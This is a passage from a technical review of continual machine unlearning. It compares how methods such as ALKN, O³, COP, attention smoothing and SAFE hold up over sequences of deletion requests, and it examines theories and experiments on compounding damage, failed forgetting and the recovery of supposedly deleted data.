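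The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct token's raw score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This helps explain why an update might overshoot. When p is 0.99, the slope is −0.01. If earlier requests have already reduced p to 0.5, the slope is −0.5, and gradient ascent initially pushes the raw score down fifty times as hard.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a related result for gradient ascent on logistic regression, a much simpler model. If two forget sets are sufficiently similar and have matching labels, then

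‖change in weights, in sequence‖ > ‖change in weights, separately‖ + T × C × √n

Both changes occur while unlearning the second set and are measured by their effect on the data. T is the number of update steps, n is the number of examples, and C is a positive constant that depends on the data. The result shows that the weights move further, but not that utility falls.

The comparison between sequential and separate requests is good evidence that order and starting point matter, but weaker evidence that overshooting is the reason. By design, the sequential model forgot each set of authors about as thoroughly, as measured by ROUGE, as the model that started afresh, so overshooting that ROUGE can detect cannot explain the gap. The sequential model might have overshot in ways that ROUGE does not detect, or earlier damage might have made it more fragile.

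Another of their experiments tests overshooting more directly. Their method, ALKN, learns a change in the weights that strengthens the target knowledge, then subtracts that change. It also steers different requests towards different weights. One component, entropic soft labels, weakens the update for material the model has already partly forgotten. The table shows results with and without this component for Phi-1.5, a small language model, over five requests to forget four TOFU authors each. The original model's utility was 0.524, and its forget ROUGE was at least 0.96 on every set of authors.

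| Method | Utility, round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Forget ROUGE, round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.477 | 0.349 | 0.081 | 0.572 | 0.103 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.482 | 0.381 | 0.184 | 0.380 | 0.323 |
| ALKN without soft labels | 0.502 | 0.417 | 0.335 | 0.363 | 0.234 |
| ALKN | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.370 | 0.331 |

Wuerkaixi and colleagues consider forgetting sufficient at a forget ROUGE of about 0.35. Without soft labels, ALKN fell well below that level by the fifth round, and its utility was 0.118 lower than with them. In the first round, when soft labels had no partial forgetting to adjust for, the difference was only 0.011. This pattern is consistent with excessive forgetting causing part of the damage.

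NPO lost a great deal of utility while its forget ROUGE stayed close to the target. Utility fell by 0.041 in the first round and by 0.125 in the fifth, even though Wuerkaixi and colleagues halved the learning rate after every request, leaving it at a sixteenth of its starting value by the fifth. Smaller updates were doing more damage, and greater forgetting, at least as measured by ROUGE, does not explain the increase.

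They also argue that the damage is worse when requests are closely related. To test this, they alternated requests to forget news articles with requests to forget Harry Potter books. Utility fell less when a Harry Potter request followed a news request than when it followed another Harry Potter request. The methods used for comparison lost much more utility on the next set of news articles. These results fit the claim, though forgetting news articles and forgetting novels may also do different amounts of damage regardless of how related the requests are.

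The ALKN paper's abstract and introduction present the method as a largely successful remedy, which overstates some of the paper's results. On TOFU, utility finished 0.070 below the original model, although the text reports a loss of less than 0.06. After requests to unlearn three Harry Potter books, ALKN's score on related knowledge had fallen from 0.694 to 0.459, and its score on general text from 0.764 to 0.562. NPO with a retain term did far worse, scoring zero on both.

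### O³ and ALKN on two benchmarks

In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) retested O³ and ALKN and found that neither kept its utility while forgetting well. They compared the two with four standard methods, each used alone and with their own addition, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP). COP removes the part of each update that would change how the network processes earlier forget sets.

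The experiments used two benchmarks, each with five requests. On TOFU, each request covered two invented authors. On RWKU, each covered four real, well-known people whom the model had learned about in its original training. The next table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B after the fifth request, with forgetting measured over everyone deleted so far. IDK trains the model to respond to questions about the target with refusals such as "I don't know". All the standard methods include a retain term. The two benchmarks calculate utility differently, so their utility scores are not comparable.

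| Method | TOFU, forget ROUGE | TOFU, exact memorisation | TOFU, utility | RWKU, forget ROUGE | RWKU, exact memorisation | RWKU, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.667 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.497 |
| O³ | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.639 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.062 |
| ALKN | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.040 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.156 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.224 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.366 |
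| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.566 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.485 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.456 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.603 |
| NPO with COP | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.571 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.605 |
| IDK | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.056 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.559 |
| IDK with COP | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.477 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.569 |

O³ failed in opposite ways on the two benchmarks. On TOFU it kept nearly all its utility but forgot poorly, with exact memorisation still at 0.91. On RWKU its answers no longer matched the facts it was meant to forget, but it lost most of its utility. Belieni and colleagues suggest that the detector explains the TOFU result, because the unmodified model answers any question that the detector fails to flag. The information meant to be deleted also stays in the original weights, so anyone who obtains them can recover it.

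ALKN's forgetting scores on TOFU were low because the model had collapsed. On RWKU, the model's utility was also low, but it still reproduced much of what it was supposed to forget.

These results contradict the earlier papers. Gao and colleagues tested O³ on five TOFU requests of the same size and found that, after the fifth, it correctly answered only 17% of the questions it was meant to forget. However, they used a different model and counted an answer as correct if its meaning was closer to the true answer than to several false ones. Exact memorisation is a harsher test because it gives the model part of the true answer to continue from.

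Some choices in the new comparison may also have disadvantaged O³ and ALKN. Belieni and colleagues used the TOFU settings for O³'s detector on RWKU. They chose each method's settings on TOFU by the harmonic mean of utility and "forget quality", a p-value from a statistical comparison with the retrained reference. That rule can favour a collapsed model. A model with utility 0.04 and p-value 0.5 scores 0.074, while a healthy one with utility 0.6 and p-value 0.01 scores only 0.020. In the experiments of Wuerkaixi and colleagues, ALKN's p-value after five requests was 0.011, so the rule could have rejected settings that kept the model usable.

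On TOFU, COP slowed the loss of utility. Between the first and fifth requests, utility fell by 0.202 with NPO alone and by 0.043 with COP added. On RWKU, adding COP to NPO made almost no difference to final utility but improved forgetting. Belieni and colleagues tried at least three times as many settings for the versions with COP, which probably improved those versions' results. They also ran each configuration only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

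With gradient ascent on RWKU, the utility scores after five successive requests were 0.569, 0.484, 0.482, 0.004 and 0.366. Each score is the harmonic mean of four values, so the lowest value after the fourth request was between 0.001 and 0.004. The fifth request partly restored utility, presumably through its retain term.

### Longer sequences on TOFU

The longest sequences of deletions are in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In separate sequences, they ran ten requests that each deleted 1% of the TOFU authors, ten that each deleted 5%, and nine that each deleted 10%. The last sequence left only 20 of the 200 authors. Their method, attention smoothing, makes a copy of the model that spreads its attention more evenly over the preceding words, which weakens the copy's recall of facts more than its grammar. The original model then learns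 to imitate the copy on the forget set, while a retain term preserves its other answers.

The scores here are averages of a utility score and a forgetting score, both out of 100. With requests of 10%, attention smoothing stayed close to 75 throughout, about the same as its 76 for a single request of that size. Gradient ascent collapsed immediately, with averages near zero. NPO and IDK began moderately well but deteriorated over the longer sequences of 5% and 10% requests. Two other methods were more stable but scored lower than attention smoothing. One trains the model to be maximally uncertain about deleted material and scored about 70. The other, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer and scored about 45.

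A model's average score can remain stable after the model has already lost its utility. After a single request to forget 10% of the authors, DPO had a utility of zero and a forgetting score of 74, for an average of 37. Its average in the sequence may therefore have stayed at about 45 only because little utility was left to lose. Attention smoothing's average of about 75 is more reassuring. Neither score can exceed 100, so its utility must have been at least about 50, compared with 76 for the original model.

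The forgetting score covers only the authors in the current request, so it would not show whether a model that had just forgotten the ninth group could again answer questions about the first.

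## Why damage accumulates, and why forgetting can fail while accuracy holds

Some models in these experiments lost accuracy faster with each request. Others stayed accurate but removed later forget sets poorly, or began to recognise deleted data again. Shi and colleagues connect these outcomes by calculating how the updates from successive rounds build on one another. They start with a linear model, where the effect of each round has an exact formula.

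### One round of unlearning in a linear model

A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an example by a weight and adding up the results. For a dataset of n examples, let X be the table of features, with one row per example, and let y be the list of correct answers. The squared loss and its gradient are

L(θ) = 1/(2n) × ‖Xθ − y‖²

∇L(θ) = 1/n × Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. One step of gradient descent on the shared objective, λ × L(R, θ) − L(F, θ), then gives

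θₜ = (I + M_F − λM_R) θₜ₋₁ − (b_F − λb_R)

with M_F = η/n_F × X_FᵀX_F and b_F = η/n_F × X_Fᵀy_F. M_R and b_R are the same quantities for the retain set.

The identity matrix I leaves the weights as they are. M_F is the step size times the curvature of the forget loss, which is how quickly the loss gets steeper as the weights move. This curvature depends only on the features. If a feature takes large values across the forget set, the curvature along its weight is high. M_R is the same quantity for the retain set. The vectors b_F and b_R contain the labels and do not depend on the current weights.

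Each round therefore multiplies the weights by a matrix and then subtracts a constant. Damage can compound because of the multiplication. A squared loss is steeper further from its minimum, so each gradient ascent step makes the next one larger. Descent steps on the retain loss, by contrast, get smaller as the weights approach its minimum.

### One weight over twenty rounds

Suppose the model has a single weight. The retained data fit best when the weight is 1, which is also where it starts. Every forget set fits best at 1.5 and has a curvature of 0.10, already multiplied by the step size. If the retain curvature, multiplied by both the step size and λ, is 0.04, one round gives

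θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + 0.10 × (θₜ₋₁ − 1.5) − 0.04 × (θₜ₋₁ − 1) = 1.06θₜ₋₁ − 0.11

The forget and retain terms cancel at a weight of 1.83, so a weight that starts there doesn't change. From any other starting weight, each round multiplies the distance from this fixed point by 1.06, so after 20 rounds the distance has grown by a factor of 1.06²⁰, or about 3.2.

With a scaled retain curvature of 0.12, the rule becomes θₜ = 0.98θₜ₋₁ − 0.03. The fixed point is now −1.5, and after 20 updates the distance from it shrinks to 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 of its original value.

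| Round | Weight, retain curvature 0.04 | Size of that round's step | Weight, retain curvature 0.12 | Size of that round's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.95 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.063 | 0.76 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.084 | 0.54 | 0.042 |
| 20 | −0.84 | 0.151 | 0.17 | 0.034 |

The two settings give identical results in the first round because the gradient of the retain loss is zero at its minimum. An operator who tested them on a single request would therefore see no difference.

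The stronger retain term limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. A retrained model would have a weight of 1 in every round, so any movement away from 1 is over-unlearning, the same kind of error that made removing informative images so damaging. With a retain curvature of 0.12, the weight still drifts towards −1.5 but never passes it. With a curvature of 0.04, the drift has no limit, and by the fortieth round the weight would be −6.7, compared with −0.4 under the stronger retain term.

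If a round takes several steps, each step multiplies the distance again. With five steps per round, the factor after 20 rounds would be 1.06¹⁰⁰, or about 340, instead of 3.2. The calculation is the same whether those 100 steps come from 20 requests or from 100 passes over one forget set.

### When the growth compounds

With many weights, the growth can occur along some directions and not others. A direction here means a particular combination of changes to the weights. The theorem in Shi and colleagues concerns a set of directions W that successive rounds have in common, and it needs two conditions:

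- A change to the weights that lies within W must still lie within W after each round's multiplication.
- Along every direction in W, the forget curvature must exceed the scaled retain curvature by at least some positive number ρ.

If both hold in every round, then for any change w within W,

‖Aₜ … A₂A₁w‖ ≥ (1 + ρ)ᵗ × ‖w‖

where Aₜ is the matrix I + M_F − λM_R for round t. In the one-weight example, ρ is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06.

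If two copies of a model start with weights that differ by w and receive the same requests, the constants cancel when one copy is subtracted from the other, so the growing product above is the difference between them after t rounds. If every round has the same fixed point, the product also describes the distance from that point. It is not the distance from the original model, and it does not directly measure lost accuracy.

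The printed proof for the case λ = 0 mistakenly treats 1 + 2ρ as being at least (1 + ρ)². The result still holds because the missing ρ² follows from the second condition. If wᵀMw is at least ρ‖w‖², then ‖Mw‖ must be at least ρ‖w‖.

Whether real forget sets meet the conditions is less clear. Shi and colleagues argue that forgetting tends to outweigh retention for moderate values of λ when both sets come from the same distribution. But the two average curvatures are then nearly equal, so their weighted difference is roughly (1 − λ) times the curvature, and growth along the directions that all the data share requires λ below about 1.

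With a larger λ, forgetting can still outweigh retention along directions specific to a few deleted examples. For example, if only one image in the dataset has a certain feature, then while that image is in the forget set, the retain curvature along the feature's weight is zero and the forget curvature is positive. The next forget set does not contain the image, so the multiplier for that weight returns to 1 and the effect does not compound. It does compound over repeated passes on a single forget set, because every pass has the same directions.

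Other analyses support the idea that forgetting can overpower retention. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* studies nearly the same matrix, with a share α of each update going to the forget set and 1 − α to the retain set. It also includes the noise from training on small random batches, which can accumulate until the weights leave the original solution. The paper derives a condition under which ascent on the forget set overpowers retention, and shows that this condition is close to exact.

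The same growth can occur with cross-entropy, which is more common than squared loss for classifiers and language models. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that gradient ascent on cross-entropy can make a network's weights and gradients grow without limit. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct answer's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of that answer. As p falls, the slope approaches −1, so the updates keep pushing the logit down. In the paper's experiments with language models, the weights also grew excessively when the objective included a retain term.

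*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows for logistic regression that if the forget and retain sets are correlated, combining gradient ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can move a model steadily away from the retrained reference. The model can end up further from the reference than it was before unlearning.

Training on the retain set may also repair less damage than the model's accuracy on that set suggests. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses random relabelling in linear regression and finds that the harm to another example depends on how much of that example a combination of the deleted examples can reproduce. Full fine-tuning on retained data can restore the model's agreement with a retrained model on the retain set, but this does not guarantee that the two agree on similar examples outside it.

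### From growing displacement to failed forgetting

A model cannot stay accurate if its weights keep moving exponentially further along directions that matter to its predictions. Shi and colleagues infer that when a network's accuracy holds steady, something must be counteracting this growth, and they identify two ways that could happen.

If later updates avoid the shared directions but new forget sets also depend on them, the network can no longer change its predictions on those sets, and later rounds remove less than the first did. The paper calls this forward failure. If later updates instead move back along the shared directions, they cancel some of the accumulated displacement that earlier deletions relied on, and the network starts to recognise the deleted data again. The paper calls this backward failure, and uses "plasticity collapse" for either failure when the model's accuracy is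 stable.

The theorem proves the growth, but linking that growth to the two failures is an interpretation. Once the data, the step size and λ are fixed, the recursion determines every later value of the weights, and nothing in it corrects for falling accuracy. In the example with a multiplier of 1.06, the weight diverges and the model becomes useless unless the weight starts at exactly 1.83.

So stable accuracy must be an extra assumption, and it can also occur when the theorem's conditions don't hold. With a multiplier of 0.98, the weight remains bounded even if no later update avoids or reverses earlier ones.

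The extension to deep networks also assumes that the network behaves almost linearly. Shi and colleagues replace the features in the matrices with the gradients of the network's outputs, measured once at the start. This approximation, known as the neural tangent kernel, is accurate only while the weights stay close to their starting values. Exponential growth would eventually make it inaccurate, so the theorem describes the early rounds better than the later rounds in which forgetting fails.

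A theory that allows for lost accuracy, weaker forgetting, or reversal fits almost any bad outcome, so its value depends on whether the details of the experiments match the proposed mechanism.

### What happened in the experiments

Shi and colleagues tested five methods: fine-tuning, NegGrad+, random relabelling, SalUn and MUNBa, which calculates a compromise between the forget and retain gradients. They used a 16-layer network (VGG-16) on Tiny-ImageNet and a 110-layer one (PreResNet-110) on CIFAR-100. Each round deleted a random 1% of the training data in one set of experiments and a whole class in the other.

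With random deletions on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on each new forget set rose as rounds accumulated for all five methods, and NegGrad+ deteriorated the most. On average, accuracy on the last forget set was about 33.2% higher than when the same method handled that request alone. The paper does not specify whether the 33.2% is a difference in percentage points or a relative increase. A single-round accuracy of 40%, for example, would rise to about 73% under the first reading and 53% under the second.

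Accuracy on retained and test data was stable in most of the Tiny-ImageNet runs. The CIFAR-100 results were much more mixed:

| Method | Tiny-ImageNet, random 1% | Tiny-ImageNet, one class | CIFAR-100, random 1% | CIFAR-100, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weakening | Weakening | Utility fell | Little forgetting even in a single round |
| NegGrad+ | Weakening | Weakening | Utility fell | Weakening |
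| Random relabelling | Weakening | Reversal | Weakening | Reversal |
| SalUn | Weakening | Reversal | Weakening | Reversal |
| MUNBa | Weakening | Weakening and reversal | Little forgetting even in a single round | Little forgetting even in a single round |

Every combination on Tiny-ImageNet showed at least one of the two failures, but only half did on CIFAR-100. Shi and colleagues exclude the two runs where utility fell, consistent with their definition, but an operator would want to know that fine-tuning and NegGrad+ lost the ability to forget on one dataset and lost accuracy on the other. The abstract's description of the collapse as "pervasive" fits Tiny-ImageNet better than CIFAR-100.

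Forgetting was reversed most clearly when whole classes were deleted. With SalUn on Tiny-ImageNet, most of the classes from 35 to 60 in the sequence were well forgotten in the rounds that deleted them but later became recognisable again.

For random deletions, the paper treats lower accuracy on the forget set as better, but a retrained model would still classify many randomly chosen images correctly. Single-round unlearning may sometimes have lowered accuracy too far, in which case part of the later rise brought the model closer to the accuracy of a retrained one. The trend shows that the methods' effect changed over the sequence, but without a retrained model for comparison, it does not show how much forgetting was missing.

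### How well the mechanism fits

In runs where forgetting weakened, the updates shrank over the sequence. Shi and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the network was becoming "frozen". But when forgetting dominates, the recursion alone predicts growing updates, and the steps in the example tripled from 0.050 to 0.151. Shrinking updates therefore fit the theory only if something was suppressing that growth. They also fit the ordinary case in which retention dominates, where there is no growth to suppress and the steps fell from 0.050 to 0.034.

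In language models, by contrast, Wuerkaixi and colleagues attribute part of the damage to cascading degradation, in which earlier requests make later ones change the weights more. Both patterns may be real, because their proof covers only gradient ascent, while all five methods in the image experiments can use retained data.

Fine-tuning is the hardest case for the theory to explain. It trains only on the retain set, so M_F is zero and the multiplier is I − λM_R. Forgetting therefore cannot outweigh retention along any direction, and the theorem does not apply. Yet forgetting still weakened under fine-tuning in both Tiny-ImageNet experiments.

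A simpler explanation for that result is that each round of fine-tuning brings the network closer to a minimum of the retain loss, so its gradients and updates shrink. The network may also keep training on images that later requests will delete. In the five-request experiment in *AMUN*, this made those images harder to remove. The same process could contribute to weakening in the other methods that train on retained data.

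To test the mechanism more directly, Shi and colleagues estimate the shared directions from the updates themselves. They stack the updates from all the rounds and find the single direction that accounts for most of their combined size. For the update uₜ in round t, the energy ratio is

ERₜ = ‖part of uₜ along that direction‖² / ‖uₜ‖²

If an update has length 5 and its component along the direction has length 3, the ratio is 9/25, or 0.36. The ratio fell towards zero as forgetting weakened, and the paper presents this as evidence that saturation of the shared directions caused the failure.

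This measure could fall without any saturation. Suppose the first update has length 3, each later one has length 1, and all of them are at right angles to one another, so they share no directions. The dominant direction is then that of the first update, so the ratio is 1 for that update and 0 for every later one. Because the real updates shrank over time, the largest early ones would have had a disproportionate influence on the estimated direction.

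To explain reversal, the paper uses the signed length of each update along the dominant direction. This length was close to zero in rounds where forgetting reversed, and it swung between large positive and negative values in the surrounding rounds. Cancellation would produce such swings, so they support the theory better than the energy ratio does. However, they come from a single run and do not establish what caused the deleted classes to return.

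The retain data are another possible cause, because the formal set-up excludes only the current forget set from them, so they could include examples from earlier forget sets. The paper defines reversal to exclude cases where the model is exposed to the forgotten data again, but it does not specify which examples the retain sets contained in the experiments.

A stronger test would vary how much successive forget sets overlap while keeping their difficulty and the unlearning method constant. If the theory is right, forgetting should fail sooner with greater overlap. Comparing random deletions with class deletions does not isolate the effect of overlap, because deleting a class also requires a much larger change in the model's predictions.

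### Forgotten images that return after ordinary training

Fine-tuning can reverse forgetting even when the fine-tuning data contains none of the deleted examples. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made a ResNet-18 forget 500 atypical airplane images from CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it on the retain set alone. For several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and random relabelling, this raised accuracy on the forgotten images from around 50% to nearly 100%.

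A retrained model went through the same fine-tuning, and its accuracy on those images stayed near 50%. The fine-tuning therefore did not improve the general ability to recognise unusual airplanes, so the unlearned models must have kept information about the specific images.

The contrast disappears for typical images, which a retrained model classifies correctly anyway. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same for images chosen at random, which are mostly typical. Tests on random forget sets can therefore miss the problem in atypical examples, which may include data from the people who are easiest to single out.

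The effect also appeared on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs in ten classes, but it was smaller. SCRUB's accuracy on atypical forgotten images rose from 85.7% to 93.4% after fine-tuning on the retain set, while the retrained model's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. SCRUB had forgotten much less to begin with, so its accuracy had less room to recover.

Longer unlearning helped in one case without solving the problem. Siddiqui and colleagues unlearned by fine-tuning on retained data with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. On CIFAR-10 they varied the length of this stage and then continued training on the retain set:

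| Epochs of unlearning | Forget accuracy after unlearning (%) | Forget accuracy after further training (%) | Test accuracy after unlearning (%) | Test accuracy after further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.50 | 99.28 | 92.52 | 93.37 |
| 30 | 77.75 | 93.63 | 91.68 | 93.22 |
| 50 | 60.00 | 82.16 | 90.25 | 93.08 |
| 100 | 41.75 | 66.14 | 88.23 | 92.80 |

The extra training restored both test accuracy and the forgotten images. An operator who adds a few epochs on the retain set to recover lost accuracy may also be undoing the forgetting.

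A simple membership test did not detect the hidden information. It was right 51.6% of the time on SCRUB's model and 52.2% on the retrained one, where chance is 50%. By this measure SCRUB looked as good as retraining, even though its forgotten images were among the easiest to recover.

The distance that unlearning moved the weights was a better guide to vulnerability, and methods that left the weights close to the original model were generally the most vulnerable. For SCRUB, accuracy also stayed high along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights, whereas it collapsed between the original and retrained models. The unlearned network apparently remained in the same region of weight space as the original, so training on the old data could take it back. Replacing the retained images with unseen test images made the recovery somewhat weaker, which fits this account.

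The methods with the greatest distance best resisted recovery, but they also had the lowest test accuracy. Distance is only correlated with durable forgetting, and random damage to the weights would also increase distance.

Siddiqui and colleagues studied single deletions, but their test closely resembles a sequence of deletions. After an operator removes F₁, the next round usually trains on retained data to protect accuracy while removing F₂. That training could undo the removal of F₁ even without the exponential growth or cancellation in the linear theory. This plausibly explains reversal when the deleted data are atypical examples. The explanation is less certain for whole classes, because the retain set then has no images with the deleted label.

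### Reversible and irreversible forgetting in language models

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) use recovery to classify what unlearning does to language models. They call forgetting reversible if brief further training restores performance on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

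Their main experiments used Yi-6B, a model with six billion parameters, and deleted material from research abstracts and computer code over up to 100 requests. After the last request, they fine-tuned the model on all the forget sets combined. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. The next table shows the results of gradient ascent at three learning rates.

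| Learning rate | Forget accuracy after 100 requests (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy after further training (%) | Retain accuracy after further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 80.8 | 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

All three models had collapsed after 100 requests. Further training almost completely reversed the collapse at the two lower learning rates, but at the highest the collapse was permanent as far as this test could show. Accuracy before the further training was of little use in predicting which models would recover, since 9.1% and 0.0% are both very low.

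The recovery on the forget set is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the airplane experiment, because the researchers trained the model on the data it was supposed to have forgotten. Some of the improvement may be new learning, and without a retrained model for comparison, we can't tell how much. The recovery on the retain set is stronger evidence, because accuracy rose from 6.2% to 65.0% even though the further training did not use those examples. The model must have kept most of the underlying ability throughout the collapse.

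Xu and colleagues looked for an earlier sign of permanent damage in the models' internal activity. For each layer, they took the two directions along which the original model's activity varied most and measured how far the average activity had moved in that plane. Averaged over the layers, the distance was 9.6 and 11.5 at the two lower learning rates and 133.2 at the highest. After the further training, it fell to 2.1 and 1.4 in the first two models but was still 104.6 in the third.

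They attribute the difference to how changes combine across layers. A small change near the output can drastically alter the model's answers while leaving the earlier layers intact, and further training can correct it quickly. Changes spread over many layers compound. As a rough illustration, if each of 30 successive layers amplifies its input by 1% more than before, the output grows by 35%. If each amplifies it by 10% more, the output is 17 times as large. This is an intuition about deep networks, not a proof of where recovery becomes impossible.

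The permanent collapse also produced a privacy score that misleadingly suggested the forgotten data had returned. The paper reports the AUC of a membership attack based on the least probable words in a passage. At the highest learning rate, the AUC fell from 70.8% to 26.1% during unlearning and rose to 74.5% after the further training, but the model still answered only 2.1% of the forget set correctly. The AUC can rebound even if the model has regained little ability, because forget-set probabilities can recover faster than retain-set probabilities, which makes the two sets easier to separate.

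Xu and colleagues found one approach that came closer to the ideal. It combined gradient ascent and a retain term with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the weights estimated to be most influential. After 50 requests, forget accuracy was 37.8% and retain accuracy 55.9%. Further training on half of the retain set raised these to 46.9% and 58.3%. In a second run with a higher learning rate, forget accuracy fell to 27.8% and retain accuracy to 51.4%, and training on unrelated data raised them only to 31.5% and 53.5%.

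The paper describes this as "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is necessary because these recovery tests used no forgotten data. In the main experiments, even 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The initial losses of 9.6 and 14.1 points on the retain set are also substantial, since forgetting is supposed to leave other knowledge unharmed.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a possible reason why so much forgetting is reversible. It finds that existing methods mostly change the dominant directions in a model's internal representations and barely change the minor ones. Further training easily reverses changes to the dominant directions, but changes to the minor ones are harder to reverse.

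The kind of text used in further training also matters, and this makes the retain set a particular risk. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to recover their full names by training it on harmless data. One set of questions covered other facts about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of authors in the retain set, in nearly the same wording as the forgotten questions.

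Training on questions with similar wording restored the forgotten names more effectively than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other facts about the authors restored none of the names, while a few updates on the similarly worded questions did restore them. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO, but training on the similarly worded questions could restore them completely. Yoon and colleagues found that these questions produced gradients much closer to those of the forgotten ones, so learning the name of a retained author also pushed the model towards naming a deleted one. Records in a real database often share a template too, so an operator who trains on the remaining records after each deletion would be using this kind of text.

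## Update rules that limit accumulated damage

Some methods limit accumulated damage by starting from the original weights for every request, or by never changing them. But the original weights still carry the influence of all the deleted data. Other methods update the latest model each time but restrict what each update can change.

### Starting again from the original weights

SAFE, the method Shen and colleagues propose, computes every new model from the original weights θ₀. When the twentieth request arrives, it starts from θ₀ rather than from the model produced after the nineteenth, and removes all twenty forget sets in a single step.

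To protect accuracy, that step needs the gradient of the loss on the current retain set, but SAFE avoids going back to the retained data. Before the first request, it computes the average gradient over the whole training set at θ₀ and stores the result. When a request arrives, it subtracts the share of the deleted examples:

gₜ = (nₜ₋₁/nₜ) × gₜ₋₁ − (1/nₜ) × (sum of the gradients of the examples in Fₜ)

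Here nₜ is the number of examples left after round t. Suppose four examples have gradients of 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2 for one weight, an average of 0.1. Deleting the second example gives (4/3) × 0.1 − 0.3/3 = 0.033, which is the average of the other three. The subtraction is exact only because every gradient is computed at the same weights, θ₀, so the method has to return to them each time.

To forget, SAFE estimates what a retrained model would predict for the deleted examples. It takes the original model's predictions and multiplies the probability of each class by a correction factor:

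q = (class's share of the data now / its original share) × (density of the class at this example now / original density)

To estimate the densities, the method projects the images onto a few random directions and fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, updating these distributions as images are deleted. The update step pulls the model's predictions on all the deleted examples towards the corrected predictions.

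This correction accounts for changes in each class's share of the data, but not for what the model memorised about one example. If 60 of 400 images deleted from CIFAR-10 are cats, the cats' share of the data falls only from 10% to 9.96%. Suppose the original model is 98% confident about an unusual picture of a cat because it trained on that picture, while a retrained model would be 10% confident. The correction factor is still close to 1, so SAFE's target stays near 98%.

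In the main experiment, Shen and colleagues deleted 400 random CIFAR-10 images in each of 20 rounds. The figures below are averages over the rounds. The descent baseline takes noisy gradient descent steps, and Unroll adds back gradients recorded during training.

| Method | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Membership attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 97.61 | 91.78 | 91.19 | 64.38 |
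| SAFE | 94.54 | 92.49 | 88.31 | 72.63 |
| Unroll | 93.59 | 90.46 | 86.97 | 74.96 |
| Descent baseline | 86.24 | 84.94 | 85.50 | 71.95 |

SAFE's test accuracy was 2.9 points below retraining's and 2.8 points above the descent baseline's. It took 2.55 seconds per request, compared with 12.90 for the next fastest method. Its forget accuracy was close to retraining's, but the membership attack succeeded more often, so the deleted images had left some trace.

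The loss did not seem to grow with the length of the sequence, since average test accuracy was 85.65% over 10 rounds and 85.80% over 40. The update rule makes this likely:

θₜ = θ₀ − γ × g/‖g‖ − noise

where g is the sum of the retention and forgetting gradients. Dividing g by its own length means that, apart from the noise, every model lies exactly γ away from θ₀. Damage therefore cannot compound, but removing 8,000 images in the twentieth round changes the weights no more than removing 400 did in the first.

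A fixed distance may not be enough for a large deletion. In another test, Shen and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class in 20 rounds of 250 images, until none were left. Accuracy on test images of that class averaged 60.10% with SAFE and 73.35% with retraining. The retrained model's accuracy on the class must be zero by the last round, but the averages don't show whether SAFE's also fell to zero.

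### What SAFE's guarantees cover

Shen and colleagues also give a bound on SAFE's regret, the running total of each round's gap from its retrained reference:

expected regret after T rounds ≤ constant × (√T + V_T)

V_T = Σ ‖θₜ* − θₜ₋₁*‖, summed from t = 1 to T

θₜ* stands for the weights of the reference in round t, so V_T is the total distance that the reference travels. The √T part grows slowly, and its share per round shrinks as the sequence gets longer. V_T need not behave so well. If each deletion moves the reference by 0.1, both parts equal 10 after 100 rounds, but after 10,000 rounds √T is 100 and V_T is 1,000. Regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, which is no better than the bound that the paper cites for an earlier method. In deep networks V_T could be large even for tiny deletions, because two training runs on nearly the same data can end far apart.

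The proof also has a gap. It bounds each round's loss by a quantity that depends on how much the step's direction changes between rounds. That quantity is zero when two successive steps point the same way, but the model can still be worse than its reference.

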